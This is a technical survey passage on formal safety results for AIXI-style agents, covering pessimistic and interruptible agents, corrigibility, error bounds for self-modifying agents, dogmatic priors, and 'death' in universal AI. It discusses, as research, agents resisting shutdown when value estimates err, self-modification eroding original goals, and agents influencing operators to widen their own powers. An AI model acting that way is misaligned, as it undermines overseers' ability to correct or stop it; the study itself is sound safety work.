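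The guarantee holds throughout the agent's life, not only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, if a program within similar limits can recognise such actions. The agent still does more than imitate the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The performance results, that the agent at least matches the mentor and eventually stops asking, hold only in the limit.

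The drawback is that $\beta$ must be very close to 1. Suppose the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, and describing the catastrophe takes another 50 bits, so $c_E$ is $2^{-50}$. To avoid the catastrophe with probability 99 per cent, $1-\beta$ must be about $7\times10^{-48}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which raises the weight of the true environment. If that weight reaches 1/2, $1-\beta$ can be about $4\times10^{-18}$.

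But the agent then respects every precedent that can be described in 50 bits, including pointless ones. For example, cycle 700,000 has never begun before. Every action in that cycle would break this precedent, so every worst case is 0 and the agent asks the mentor. A number up to a million takes about 30 bits in a code that also marks where the number ends. If 20 bits are enough for the rest of the description, then with probability 99 per cent the mentor has to choose every one of the first million actions. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that it was not clear to him how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism needed for safety.

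The theorem also protects only against what is new. If the mentor has caused $E$ once, the bound no longer applies to it.

### The premises side by side

| Theorem | Exact maximisation | Truth among the hypotheses | Infinite time | Agent outside its environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | Yes, but ties are harmless | No | No | Partly: it can rewrite itself, but percepts cannot depend on this |
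| Interruptible Q-learning | Only in the limit | The environment must be a finite Markov decision process | Yes | Yes: the interruption acts directly on the agent |
| Interruptible universal agent | Yes, for its current model | Yes | Yes | Yes, as for Q-learning |
| BoMAI | Yes, when it picks the most probable model | Yes | Yes | Yes: nobody tampers with the computer |
| Pessimistic agent | Yes, because a worst case of 0 must lose to any positive one | Yes, together with the variants $\mu_E$ | Only for its performance | Yes: nothing alters its weights |

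A program can sometimes satisfy the premise of exact maximisation. The self-modification theorem holds for any beliefs, so it could apply to a small planner that calculates values exactly, has a constant discount and knows what each rewrite would do. The theorems about the universal agent, BoMAI and the pessimistic agent are harder to apply to programs, because their generality comes from hypothesis classes too large for any practical program to search.

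In the last column, a program on a real computer always falls short to some degree, because its actions might affect the memory that holds its weights and code. The theorems on interruption and BoMAI assume this can't happen. The self-modification theorem lets the agent change its code, but only by naming a new policy, and with full knowledge of the result.

### Results that relax a premise

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) removes the need for infinite time. It considers a learner with a mentor and a finite number $T$ of steps. At each step the chosen action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the probability of surviving all $T$ steps is the product. Even 0.999 per step leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The aim is for the learner to survive with nearly the same probability as the mentor, with a gap that shrinks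 to zero as $T$ grows. The designers have to fix $T$ in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it. A guarantee for a known number of steps is more useful to someone running a program than one that holds only after some unknown episode.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the realistic agent's resistance to correction. It gives a procedure that turns a goal into one whose optimal policy accepts updates and interruptions. Under a stated condition, that policy otherwise acts like an optimal policy for the original goal. The result relaxes the premise of a fixed goal, but it still assumes exact maximisation because it concerns optimal policies.

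*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that some departure from ordinary reward maximisation is necessary. No single reward function, if the agent maximises its discounted sum, satisfies all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment that includes an off switch and a way for the agent to tamper with its reward. The two papers are compatible if the transformed goals are not ordinary rewards for outcomes. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves a similar result, that under a further condition every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist.

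The premise that the truth is among the hypotheses fails for AIXI if the world contains a second AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two attempts to repair this. Reflective AIXI, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is exactly as uncomputable as the environments it considers, so they can include agents like itself. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, so, according to the paper, it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, the situation the self-modification theorem was meant to address.

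## Calculating what a small error does to a guarantee

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises utility exactly never rewrites itself into something worse by its original utility function. No program does this on a realistic problem, so Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but allowed the agent small errors. They found that errors in what the agent knows reduce its utility by a fixed amount however long it runs, while an error in how it chooses can reduce its utility further with every step until none remains.

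### Four errors and their bounds

Tětek and colleagues define four kinds of imperfect agent:

- An agent with an optimisation error chooses an action whose value is up to $\varepsilon$ below that of the best action. The value of an action includes the effect of the successor policy it installs.
- A misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to $\varepsilon$ per step.
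- An ignorant agent has inaccurate beliefs. After any history and action, the probability it gives to any set of next percepts is off by at most $\varepsilon$.
- An impatient agent discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ that is smaller than the correct factor $\gamma^*$.

The last three agents maximise perfectly, given what they believe and want.

Tětek and colleagues do not divide the value by the total discount. With a utility of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so an error of 0.01 on this scale corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 in Leike and Hutter's definition. The table shows the most that each agent can lose from a given step on.

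| Error | Bound on the loss | Size of the error | Loss allowed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ at step $t$ | 0.01 | 0.027 at step 101, 1.5 at step 501, 100 from step 918 |
| Utility | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.01 | 2 |
| Belief | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 0.01 | 99.5 |
| Belief | the same | 0.0001 | 2 |
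| Discounting | about $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^k-1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^k=\frac12$ | 0.98 instead of 0.99 | 42 |

(The approximate formula for discounting lacks a minus sign in the paper. The version here follows from the paper's exact bound.)

The utility bound is the easiest to derive. If the utility is off by at most 0.01 in every step, the agent's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most 1. The agent may overrate a bad policy by 1 and underrate the best one by 1, so it loses at most 2. It can lose the full 2 when one action is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but its utility function gives 0.99 to both, because it may then take the worse action forever.

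An error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs can have about fifty times the effect of an equal error in its utility. In each step, the agent's predictions can diverge from what actually happens with a probability of 1 per cent. After 69 steps, the probability that they have diverged can reach one half, and once they diverge, the rewards the agent expected may be unrelated to the rewards it gets. The estimate for one fixed policy can therefore be off by up to 49.75. As with utility, this bound doubles when the agent compares two policies.

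Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the loss is about two thirds of the maximum. The agent earns 1 per step until something breaks. One action never breaks it, and the other has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it each time. The agent believes that both actions have a 1 per cent chance, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one. If it always takes the risky one, it earns about 34 instead of 100.

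Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the same formula for Markov decision processes and proved that it is exact for a fixed policy. In their worst case, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model has a 1 per cent chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward. This has the same effect on the model's estimate of future reward as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to $0.99\times0.99=0.9801$. An error in a reward affects only the step in which it occurs, but an error about where an action leads affects all the steps after it. The older form of this bound, the simulation lemma, grows in proportion to the error. It allows a loss of 99 for an error of 0.01 and 198 for an error of 0.02, although the largest possible loss is 100.

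The impatient agent can make mistakes when the better option requires waiting. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 per step for 35 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for 35 steps and 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.98, the first option is slightly better, so the agent takes it. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first option is worth about 30 and the second about 70.

None of these three losses grows over time. The agent maximises perfectly by its own beliefs, utility and discount factor, so by those standards the original theorem applies to it and every later policy is as good as the first.

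### An optimisation error that grows

The proof for the optimisation error takes three lines. Suppose that from step $t$ on, the agent can expect to lose $\delta$ because of the policies it has installed. At step 1, this loss counts only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent is $\varepsilon$-optimal at the start, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon$, and therefore

$$\delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

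The loss also cannot exceed the maximum possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the loss is 0 at every step, which gives a shorter proof of the original theorem.

An agent can come close to this bound. In Tětek and colleagues' example, a useful action earns 1 and a useless one earns 0, and each policy installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 917 policies take the useful action, and every policy from the 918th on takes the useless one. At step 1 the plan is worth 99.99, which is 0.01 less than the best possible, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may adopt it even though it will be worth nothing at step 918.

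The loss in discounted value at the start is only 0.01, so anyone who cares only about that value has no reason to object. But designers often discount because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and they still want the agent to work at its thousandth step. In slides from 2021, Tětek and colleagues identified exponential discounting as the cause. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With a factor of 0.9 the agent can lose everything by step 67, and with 0.999 it takes about 11,500 steps.

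Reducing the error helps little. With a factor of 0.99, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $2\times10^{-44}$ to keep the loss below 1 until step 10,000.

### A guarantee at the start or at every history

Self-modification does not cause the loss in the chain of policies. One fixed policy that counts its steps and switches to the useless action at step 918 has the same value at the start and the same loss later. Tětek and colleagues write that the loss of an agent that cannot modify itself stays at $\varepsilon$. By their definitions, this is true only if the agent is $\varepsilon$-optimal at every history it reaches, but their theorem assumes $\varepsilon$-optimality only at the empty history.

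If the agent has to be $\varepsilon$-optimal at every history, the loss never exceeds $\varepsilon$, with or without self-modification. In the example, the plan to stop at step 918 has a loss of 0.00994 at step 1, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. At step 2 the same plan has a loss of 0.01004, so the agent has to give it up. The agent may then switch to a plan to stop one step later, postpone again at each following step, and so never stop.

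Many programs make a fresh error in each decision because they estimate how good each action is by assuming they will act well afterwards. These losses add up without compounding, so if every decision is at most $\delta$ worse than the best one, the total loss from any step on is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 1, whether counted from step 1 or step 10,000.

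| What holds | Loss allowed at step 1 | At step 501 | At step 918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is within 0.01 of optimal at the start | 0.01 | 1.5 | 100 |
| The policy is within 0.01 of optimal at every history | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every single decision is within 0.01 of the best one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So which row applies to an approximation of AIXI? None of the papers answers this, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

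The limit computable version of AIXI belongs in the second row. Leike and Hutter's definition covers every history, so a loss cannot build up unnoticed in the distant future, but this holds only for the program's final answers and for value in the mixture $\xi$. The definition also assumes a fixed policy, so if the program can overwrite its own code, its successor needs a separate guarantee.

MC-AIXI and other sampling planners belong in the third row because they search again in every cycle instead of committing to an earlier plan. A bad search in cycle 10 does not make the search in cycle 11 worse unless it led to an action that cannot be undone, and the value of that action already includes the loss. The third row needs a number for $\delta$, but no theorem gives one for a search of 500 simulations. In the chain of decisions that Orseau and Munos described, $\delta$ is a large part of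 the total value.

A planner that plans once and then carries out the plan falls into the first row. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses less than 0.01 of the value at the start by ignoring everything after step 917. If it plans again at each step, the horizon moves forward with it, so it never reaches a step it hasn't planned for. If it instead writes a replacement for itself, tests the replacement on 917 steps and hands over control permanently, nobody has checked what the replacement does from step 918 on.

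If an operator checks the agent every 100 steps and restores a policy that is within 0.01 of optimal from there on, the loss between two checks stays below 0.028, however long the agent runs. Tětek and colleagues exclude such corrections from their model and call for more research on them. The check is difficult for AIXI because no program can certify in general that a policy is within a given distance of optimal.

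### What error does to "never"

The bound on the optimisation error also holds only on average over histories. Tětek and colleagues show why with an example in which one possible first percept is rare. The first percept is $\alpha$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ and $\beta$ otherwise. (The paper swaps the two percepts by mistake.) The agent then takes action $a$, which earns 1 in every later step, or action $b$, which earns 0. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

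The agent may install a successor that takes $a$ after $\beta$ and $b$ after $\alpha$. The successor loses 99 if $\alpha$ occurs, but the expected loss is $99/10{,}000=0.0099$, which is within the tolerance. If $\varepsilon$ is a millionth instead, $\alpha$ has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and the agent may still take $b$ after $\alpha$ and lose 99.

In this example, the value guarantee degrades gradually, because the expected loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$. But the behaviour guarantee "the agent never takes $b$" is true for $\varepsilon=0$ and false for every $\varepsilon>0$. We therefore can't use a behaviour theorem that assumes $\varepsilon=0$ to infer what happens when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

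A weaker guarantee about behaviour still holds. If taking a forbidden action always lowers value by at least $\Delta$, and the agent's expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$, then the probability of the action is at most about $\varepsilon/\Delta$. In the example this gives $0.01/99$, again about 1 in 10,000. Designers can use this bound by assigning a large loss to the forbidden action. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, with accepting correction weighted far above the task. Violations of most of the criteria for accepting correction then grow in proportion to the planning and model errors, and shrink as the designers increase the safety margins.

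The probability in this argument is the agent's own estimate. If that estimate is off by 0.01, the true probability of $\alpha$ can be 0.0101, and the expected loss is then 1 instead of 0.0099. An error of 0.01 is small next to a probability of one half, but it is a hundred times the probability the agent assigns to $\alpha$. Suwandi finds the same effect for predictors that approximate a Bayesian mixture. A bound on the average prediction error allows the error at a particular history to be larger by a factor of one over that history's probability, and he proves that this factor is unavoidable.

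Requiring $\varepsilon$-optimality at every history excludes the loss of 99 after $\alpha$, but error can still erase a small lead, like the one in the near tie between left and right at the start. Suppose that letting the operator shut it down is worth 50.015 to an agent and resisting is worth 50. If the agent's estimates are off by up to 0.01, they may come out as 50.005 for allowing shutdown and 50.01 for resisting, and it resists. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that errors in the estimates cannot change the choice if the best action leads by more than twice the largest error, which here means a lead of more than 0.02.

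The condition applies to any decision that depends on a threshold. Suwandi considers agents that hand control to a mentor when a predicted value crosses a threshold, and he derives how far the value must be from the threshold for an approximate agent to make the same decision as the ideal one. He also gives a cautious threshold that makes the approximate agent defer whenever the ideal agent would. For example, if the ideal agent defers below 0.50 and the predictions are off by at most 0.02, the approximate agent should defer below 0.52, though it will then defer more often than necessary.

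Suwandi constructs a case in which even agreement on when to defer does not ensure that the agent avoids the dangerous event in each particular task. The mentor supervises the agent only when it defers.

### Are the worst cases too pessimistic?

Tětek and colleagues write that their results do not imply that every such agent will perform this badly. They study worst cases because these determine whether a formal guarantee is possible, which is the right question for someone who wants to know whether a theorem about an ideal agent applies to a program. A bound of 99.5 out of 100 means that no guarantee remains, but it does not predict that the program will fail.

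Random errors do less damage than worst-case errors, but only by a limited factor. If the utility is randomly 0.01 too high or too low, independently for each history and action, Tětek and colleagues give an environment in which the expected loss is 0.5, compared with a worst case of 2. For random errors of 0.01 in the beliefs, their lower bound on the loss is about 11, against an upper bound of 99.5. Errors that tend to cancel out still mislead the agent, because it picks the action that looks best, and an action often looks best because the error favours it.

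They have no such result for the optimisation error, where the worst case looks more special. To lose everything by step 918, the agent has to save its entire tolerance for the distant future. An agent that loses the same amount in every step can lose at most 0.0001 per step, because that adds up to 0.01, and its total loss counted from any later step is also 0.01.

There is some reason to expect errors to fall late, though. Discounting makes a late loss look small to the agent, so a program that saves computation will first cut its computation about the distant future. Tětek and colleagues suspect that many realistic models of imperfect agents would show the same exponential decline over long periods if nobody corrected the agent from outside, but they leave this to further research. Nobody appears to have measured this decline in a real agent.

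### Is self-modification really free and unlimited?

The model lets the agent install any policy that has a name, at any time and without penalty. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates what real agents can do. The overestimate did not weaken their theorem, because an agent that chooses not to modify itself when every option is available will make the same choice when it has fewer. It matters more for a result about decline, because a real agent may be unable to install the successor that does the damage.

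Tětek and colleagues answer that an agent in a complex environment may be able to turn a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one over time, for example by influencing its operators. A penalty for each change would also not help much if the agent discounts future rewards. A penalty of 1 for changing the policy at step 919 lowers the value at step 1 by only 0.0001. A fixed policy can show the same decline, so an agent that cannot modify itself is safe only if it is close to optimal at every history.

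Limits on self-modification do matter for the usual guarantee for a learner, which is that with enough examples it will, with high probability, predict new cases nearly as well as the best rule it could have chosen. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines agents that choose changes to their own learning method by how well the changes score on limited evidence. It proves that these agents keep this guarantee for every possible source of data exactly when there is a fixed limit to the complexity of all the rules that their changes can ever make available. Without that limit, an agent can keep adding rules until one fits the evidence by accident.

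Current systems are much more restricted than the model. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents worked on a benchmark of programming problems and could rewrite a statement of their own values in each iteration, while a separate set of rules stayed fixed. The average final scores of the six groups were spread three times as widely when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. The revised statements became longer and more specific to the task, so the agents drifted from the values they started with. Each group had only ten runs of limited length, and the scores measure success at the task, not adherence to the original values, so the test would not detect a decline that takes 500 steps to reach 1.5 per cent.

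## Comparing the prior and hypotheses of the ideal and the program

The bounds on the loss from small errors all measure that loss by the ideal agent's own standard, which for AIXI is expected reward under the mixture $\xi$. That standard depends on the weights in $\xi$, and most programs use different weights and far fewer hypotheses. A program can therefore be within a small $\varepsilon$ of AIXI and still act badly.

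### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how to make AIXI follow almost any policy. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as always going left, and any universal mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces the same percepts as $\xi$ while the agent acts as $\pi$ would, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Then give $\nu$ most of the weight:

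$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every lower semicomputable environment still has positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture too.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the normalised weights are about 99 per cent for $\nu$ and 1 per cent for $\xi$. While the agent goes left, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves these weights unchanged. Going right is worth 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most 0.0099 in the mixture. AIXI therefore goes left at every history where it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If going left gives a reward of 0.05 per cycle and going right would give 1, AIXI goes left forever and never learns that going right is better.

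Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior because the agent keeps following $\pi$ to avoid permanent zero reward. The machine described earlier, on which a program that always takes the same action comes within 0.01 of AIXI, is a special case.

AIXI deviates from $\pi$ only when following $\pi$ is worth almost nothing. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ is right about every third bit. With a long horizon, following $\pi$ is worth about 1/3, so AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing, which earns 1/2. With a horizon of one cycle, following $\pi$ is worth almost nothing whenever $\pi$ is about to predict the wrong bit, so the threat doesn't stop AIXI from deviating.

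For any computable policy and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the construction gives a universal mixture whose AIXI has a starting value within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's in every environment, computable or not. So if a computable policy has a Legg–Hutter score close to the minimum on one machine, the AIXI of some other machine also scores close to the minimum on the first. On a suitable machine, doing nothing scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

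If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal mixture under which the policy's actions are the only optimal ones at every history it can produce. MC-AIXI with a fixed random seed and a lifetime of 10,000 cycles and a program that always goes left are therefore each exactly AIXI for some prior.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all lower semicomputable environments, another optimality property that does not depend on the choice of a particular machine. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class Hutter considered.

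Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h$ that both can produce. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of $h$, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

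The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. For example, suppose $\pi$ always goes left and $\tilde\pi$ goes right in cycle 5. Take an environment that gives no reward for the first four cycles, then gives reward 1 in every cycle from the fifth on only if the agent goes left in cycle 5. There $\pi$ gets more reward than $\tilde\pi$, so $\tilde\pi$ does not Pareto dominate $\pi$. Such an environment exists for every policy and every alternative that acts differently, so every policy is Pareto optimal.

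### What "close to AIXI" is worth

Calling a program "close to AIXI" is informative only if the prior is specified, because every computable policy is close to AIXI under some prior. The claim then means that the program earns nearly the highest average reward over all environments, weighted by that prior. How much this matters depends on whether the weights are reasonable.

One remedy is to allow only natural universal machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to require short translations to and from a reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

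Their figures suggest that it would not exclude a simple dogmatic prior either. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, translating from the ordinary machine to the dogmatic one takes only 7 bits. The reverse translation takes about as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and a policy like "always go left" takes very few bits to describe.

Under every universal prior, even a dogmatic one, AIXI's expectations about its own policy converge to the truth, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. But an agent can meet both guarantees after walking into a trap, and Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to explore even when it expects exploring to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward.

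Anyone who wants to use a safety theorem about AIXI should therefore check whether it covers all universal machines or only some. For example, "AIXI never goes right" is true on a machine that is dogmatic about going left, at least while AIXI still expects some reward from going left, but false on the machine that is dogmatic about going right.

MC-AIXI's prior is easier to inspect because it depends only on the shapes of the trees. Swapping the two branches below a node doesn't change a tree's code length, so the prior treats both values of an action bit alike. If every bit pattern codes an action, all first actions have equal value before the agent has any experience. Someone could still make a Bayesian agent of this kind dogmatic by reweighting the hypotheses. Leike and Hutter write that this is possible for any mixture over environments that react to the agent, except for ergodic Markov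 decision processes with a horizon that grows without bound.

### Neth's dilemma

The two best-known problems with Solomonoff's theory are that its prior depends on the choice of universal machine and that no program can compute the prior. The standard reply to the first is that the choice stops mattering with enough data. The predictors of all universal machines converge with probability 1 to whatever computable probabilities generate the data, and so to each other. The standard reply to the second is that programs can approximate the prior.

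Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that these replies are in tension, because computable approximations do not always converge to each other.

The earlier proof that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable gives an example. Let $p$ be any computable approximation, and let D be the program that always prints the bit to which $p$ assigns the lower probability. Let $q$ be the predictor that gives half its weight to $p$ and half to the hypothesis that D is running. Then $q$ is computable and has one more hypothesis than $p$, so it is at least as good a candidate for an approximation of the ideal.

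When both predictors run on the output of D, $p$ never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. After 20 bits, $p$ has therefore given the sequence a probability of at most $2^{-20}$, and $q$ assigns a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent to D being the source. From then on, $q$ predicts each bit with near certainty. The probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give the next bit differ by at least 0.25 at the start and eventually by about 0.5 or more, and further data never closes this gap.

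A user of $p$ can reply that $p$ gives D's infinite output probability 0, so there is no reason to worry about D. That is coherent, but it abandons the purpose of a universal prior, which was to do well in every computable environment, including D. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that every computable method has restrictive assumptions, and that studying those assumptions is more useful than trying to approximate universality.

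A stronger guarantee holds for programs that share their hypotheses. If two mixtures over context trees of the same depth give each tree weights that differ by a factor of at most 1,000, the probabilities they give to any sequence also differ by a factor of at most 1,000. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor that gave the actual outcome probability $p$ loses $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the two mixtures' total losses never differ by more than 10 bits, however long the sequence. For prediction, the choice of hypotheses therefore matters much more than the choice of weights.

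Neither this answer nor the original reply about convergence extends to agents that act. An AIXI that is dogmatic about going left and one that is dogmatic about going right see different percepts because they take different actions. Each can predict its own percepts perfectly, yet the two may never agree about what to do.

### When the class omits the true environment

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, so assuming that it contains the true environment $\mu$ amounts to assuming that the world is computable. That may be false, but it is a much weaker assumption than the one MC-AIXI needs, which is that context trees of bounded depth generate the percepts.

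Suppose an agent can press a lever, which earns 1, or wait, which earns 0. A warning light comes on at random in 1 per cent of cycles, and pressing the lever exactly 60 cycles later damages a machine and earns −50 instead of 1. If a cycle takes 4 bits, a context of 96 bits covers 24 cycles, so no tree can connect the damage to the light. The best available tree predicts that each press has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage. Pressing is then worth $0.99-0.50=0.49$ on average, so the agent presses in every cycle. An agent that remembered the light would wait in the dangerous cycles and earn 0.99 on average.

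The guarantees for MC-AIXI behave differently here:

- The bound on the total prediction error compares the program with the best tree, so it still holds. But for this environment the bound grows by about 0.056 per cycle, so it no longer forces the average error to zero. The actual average squared error stays at about 0.02.
- The bound on errors in value assumes that trees generate the environment. Since they do not, it implies nothing.
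- The theorem about the average reward of an agent that plans to the end of its life makes the same kind of assumption and also implies nothing.

An average squared error of 0.02 is small on a scale that goes up to 2, but almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent of cycles in which the agent causes damage.

Sterkenburg states two general theorems that show which guarantees carry over from the ideal to the program. Under the first, a mixture's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, provided the truth is in its class. Under the second, a mixture's total logarithmic loss on any sequence, whatever generated it, exceeds that of any hypothesis $i$ in its class by at most $-\log w(i)$.

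A mixture always predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis. No comparable result holds for acting, since the agent with the best available tree still damages the machine.

The bound on loss also means that enlarging a class adds little to the total prediction loss. If a designer gives half the weight to the old mixture and half to a new one with longer memory, the combined predictor loses at most 1 bit more in total than the better of the two. If the longer memory predicts much better, the old class omitted something important. If it predicts no better, the class may still not contain the truth, because the missing pattern could need an even longer memory.

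It may also not be enough for the hypotheses to include the truth. Trees about 250 bits deep could represent the warning light, but they cannot skip the bits between the light and the present. They would therefore need a separate leaf for every pattern of those bits, and the agent would have to learn each leaf separately.

Some safety theorems give no guarantee when the agent's hypothesis class omits the true environment. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent causes an unprecedented event with probability at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. As $w(\mu)$ goes to 0, this bound rises above 1 and no longer restricts anything. If a designer replaced the agent's much larger class with context trees, the program would still be cautious, but only about environments that context trees can represent, which may not include the true one.

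### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability in AIXI's mixture as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" considers hypotheses whose probabilities can sum to less than 1, and treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. It proves that this is equivalent to adding a death state, which the agent can never leave and which gives reward 0 in every cycle, because every policy has the same value in both versions. An agent with such hypotheses therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even if its designers never specified one.

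Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but the hidden 0 means that it can. Suppose an agent knows that staying earns 0.3 in each cycle and that another action will certainly end the interaction.

| Reward range | Value of staying | Value of ending, as missing probability | Value of ending, as a death state that shifts with the other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
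| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −1 |

When probability is missing, whether the agent continues or ends the interaction depends on the range of rewards. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIMU, the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, AIMU avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can.

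They suggest that designers might use this as a safety mechanism, since an agent with negative rewards would end itself once it became capable of doing so, without anyone having to specify a forbidden act. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be hard.

None of this applies to MC-AIXI. Its probabilities for the next percept always add up to 1, so it assigns no probability to the percepts ending. If we subtract 1 from every reward and keep the same bit codes, the expected total reward of every policy over a horizon of 6 cycles falls by exactly 6, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Making the rewards negative in this way would therefore not lead MC-AIXI to switch itself off.

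The program can be switched off, but none of its hypotheses include that. It therefore has no reason to protect the off switch or press it, unless it has learned that certain rewards tend to come near the switch. Designers can restore death to the model by adding an explicit death state, but then they have to choose its reward.

Martin and colleagues also show that surviving shifts AIXI's beliefs towards hypotheses that predict less risk. Suppose the true environment has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each cycle, and a second hypothesis predicts the same percepts without any risk. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the relative weight of the true hypothesis by 0.9. If the two start out equal, the true one has only 11 per cent of their combined weight after 20 cycles. The environment ending would be evidence for the true hypothesis, but the agent can never observe it.

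If AIXI avoids a risky action, by contrast, surviving gives it no evidence about that action, so it may go on believing that the action is fatal. MC-AIXI does not have this belief.

Wyeth and Hutter interpret the missing probability as ignorance rather than death. Sterkenburg finds the death interpretation odd because the framework is supposed to be able to encode anything in its sequence of percepts, including the end of the interaction. Theorems about AIXI's own death therefore depend on missing probability, a formal feature that computable programs usually lack and whose meaning is disputed even for AIXI.

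### An agent missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis contains AIXI as a part of the world. Each hypothesis takes the actions as input from outside, as a game takes a player's moves. Such an agent might not protect its own hardware.

AIXI can represent some damage to the computer. One of its hypotheses might be a detailed simulation of the room, including the computer, that stops producing percepts when something crushes the computer. The missing percepts count as reward 0 from then on, so AIXI would avoid letting the computer be crushed if this hypothesis had enough weight.

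The harder case is damage that changes which actions the computer produces. Suppose the agent earns 1 in each cycle for choosing the right one of two doors, and a fault would make the computer choose at random from then on, earning 0.5 on average. AIXI calculates future rewards assuming that it will always choose the best action, so it expects 1 per cycle with or without the fault and would accept the fault for an extra 0.01.

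Cole Wyeth, who has written several papers on AIXI with Hutter, holds that nobody has shown this for approximations of AIXI. The argument does not transfer directly, because it starts from AIXI being uncomputable, whereas an approximation is a program and could in principle be one of another program's hypotheses.

Approximations of AIXI also tend to be too complex to belong to their own hypothesis classes. AIXItl needs about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle, so no program limited to $t$ steps can simulate it, and no context tree of ordinary size reproduces MC-AIXI's search. But a program can learn to avoid damage without a model of itself. If bumping into a wall lowers the next few rewards, a context tree will learn this. It cannot learn from its own experience that some damage is final, because its history ends when such damage occurs.

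### Reflective oracles

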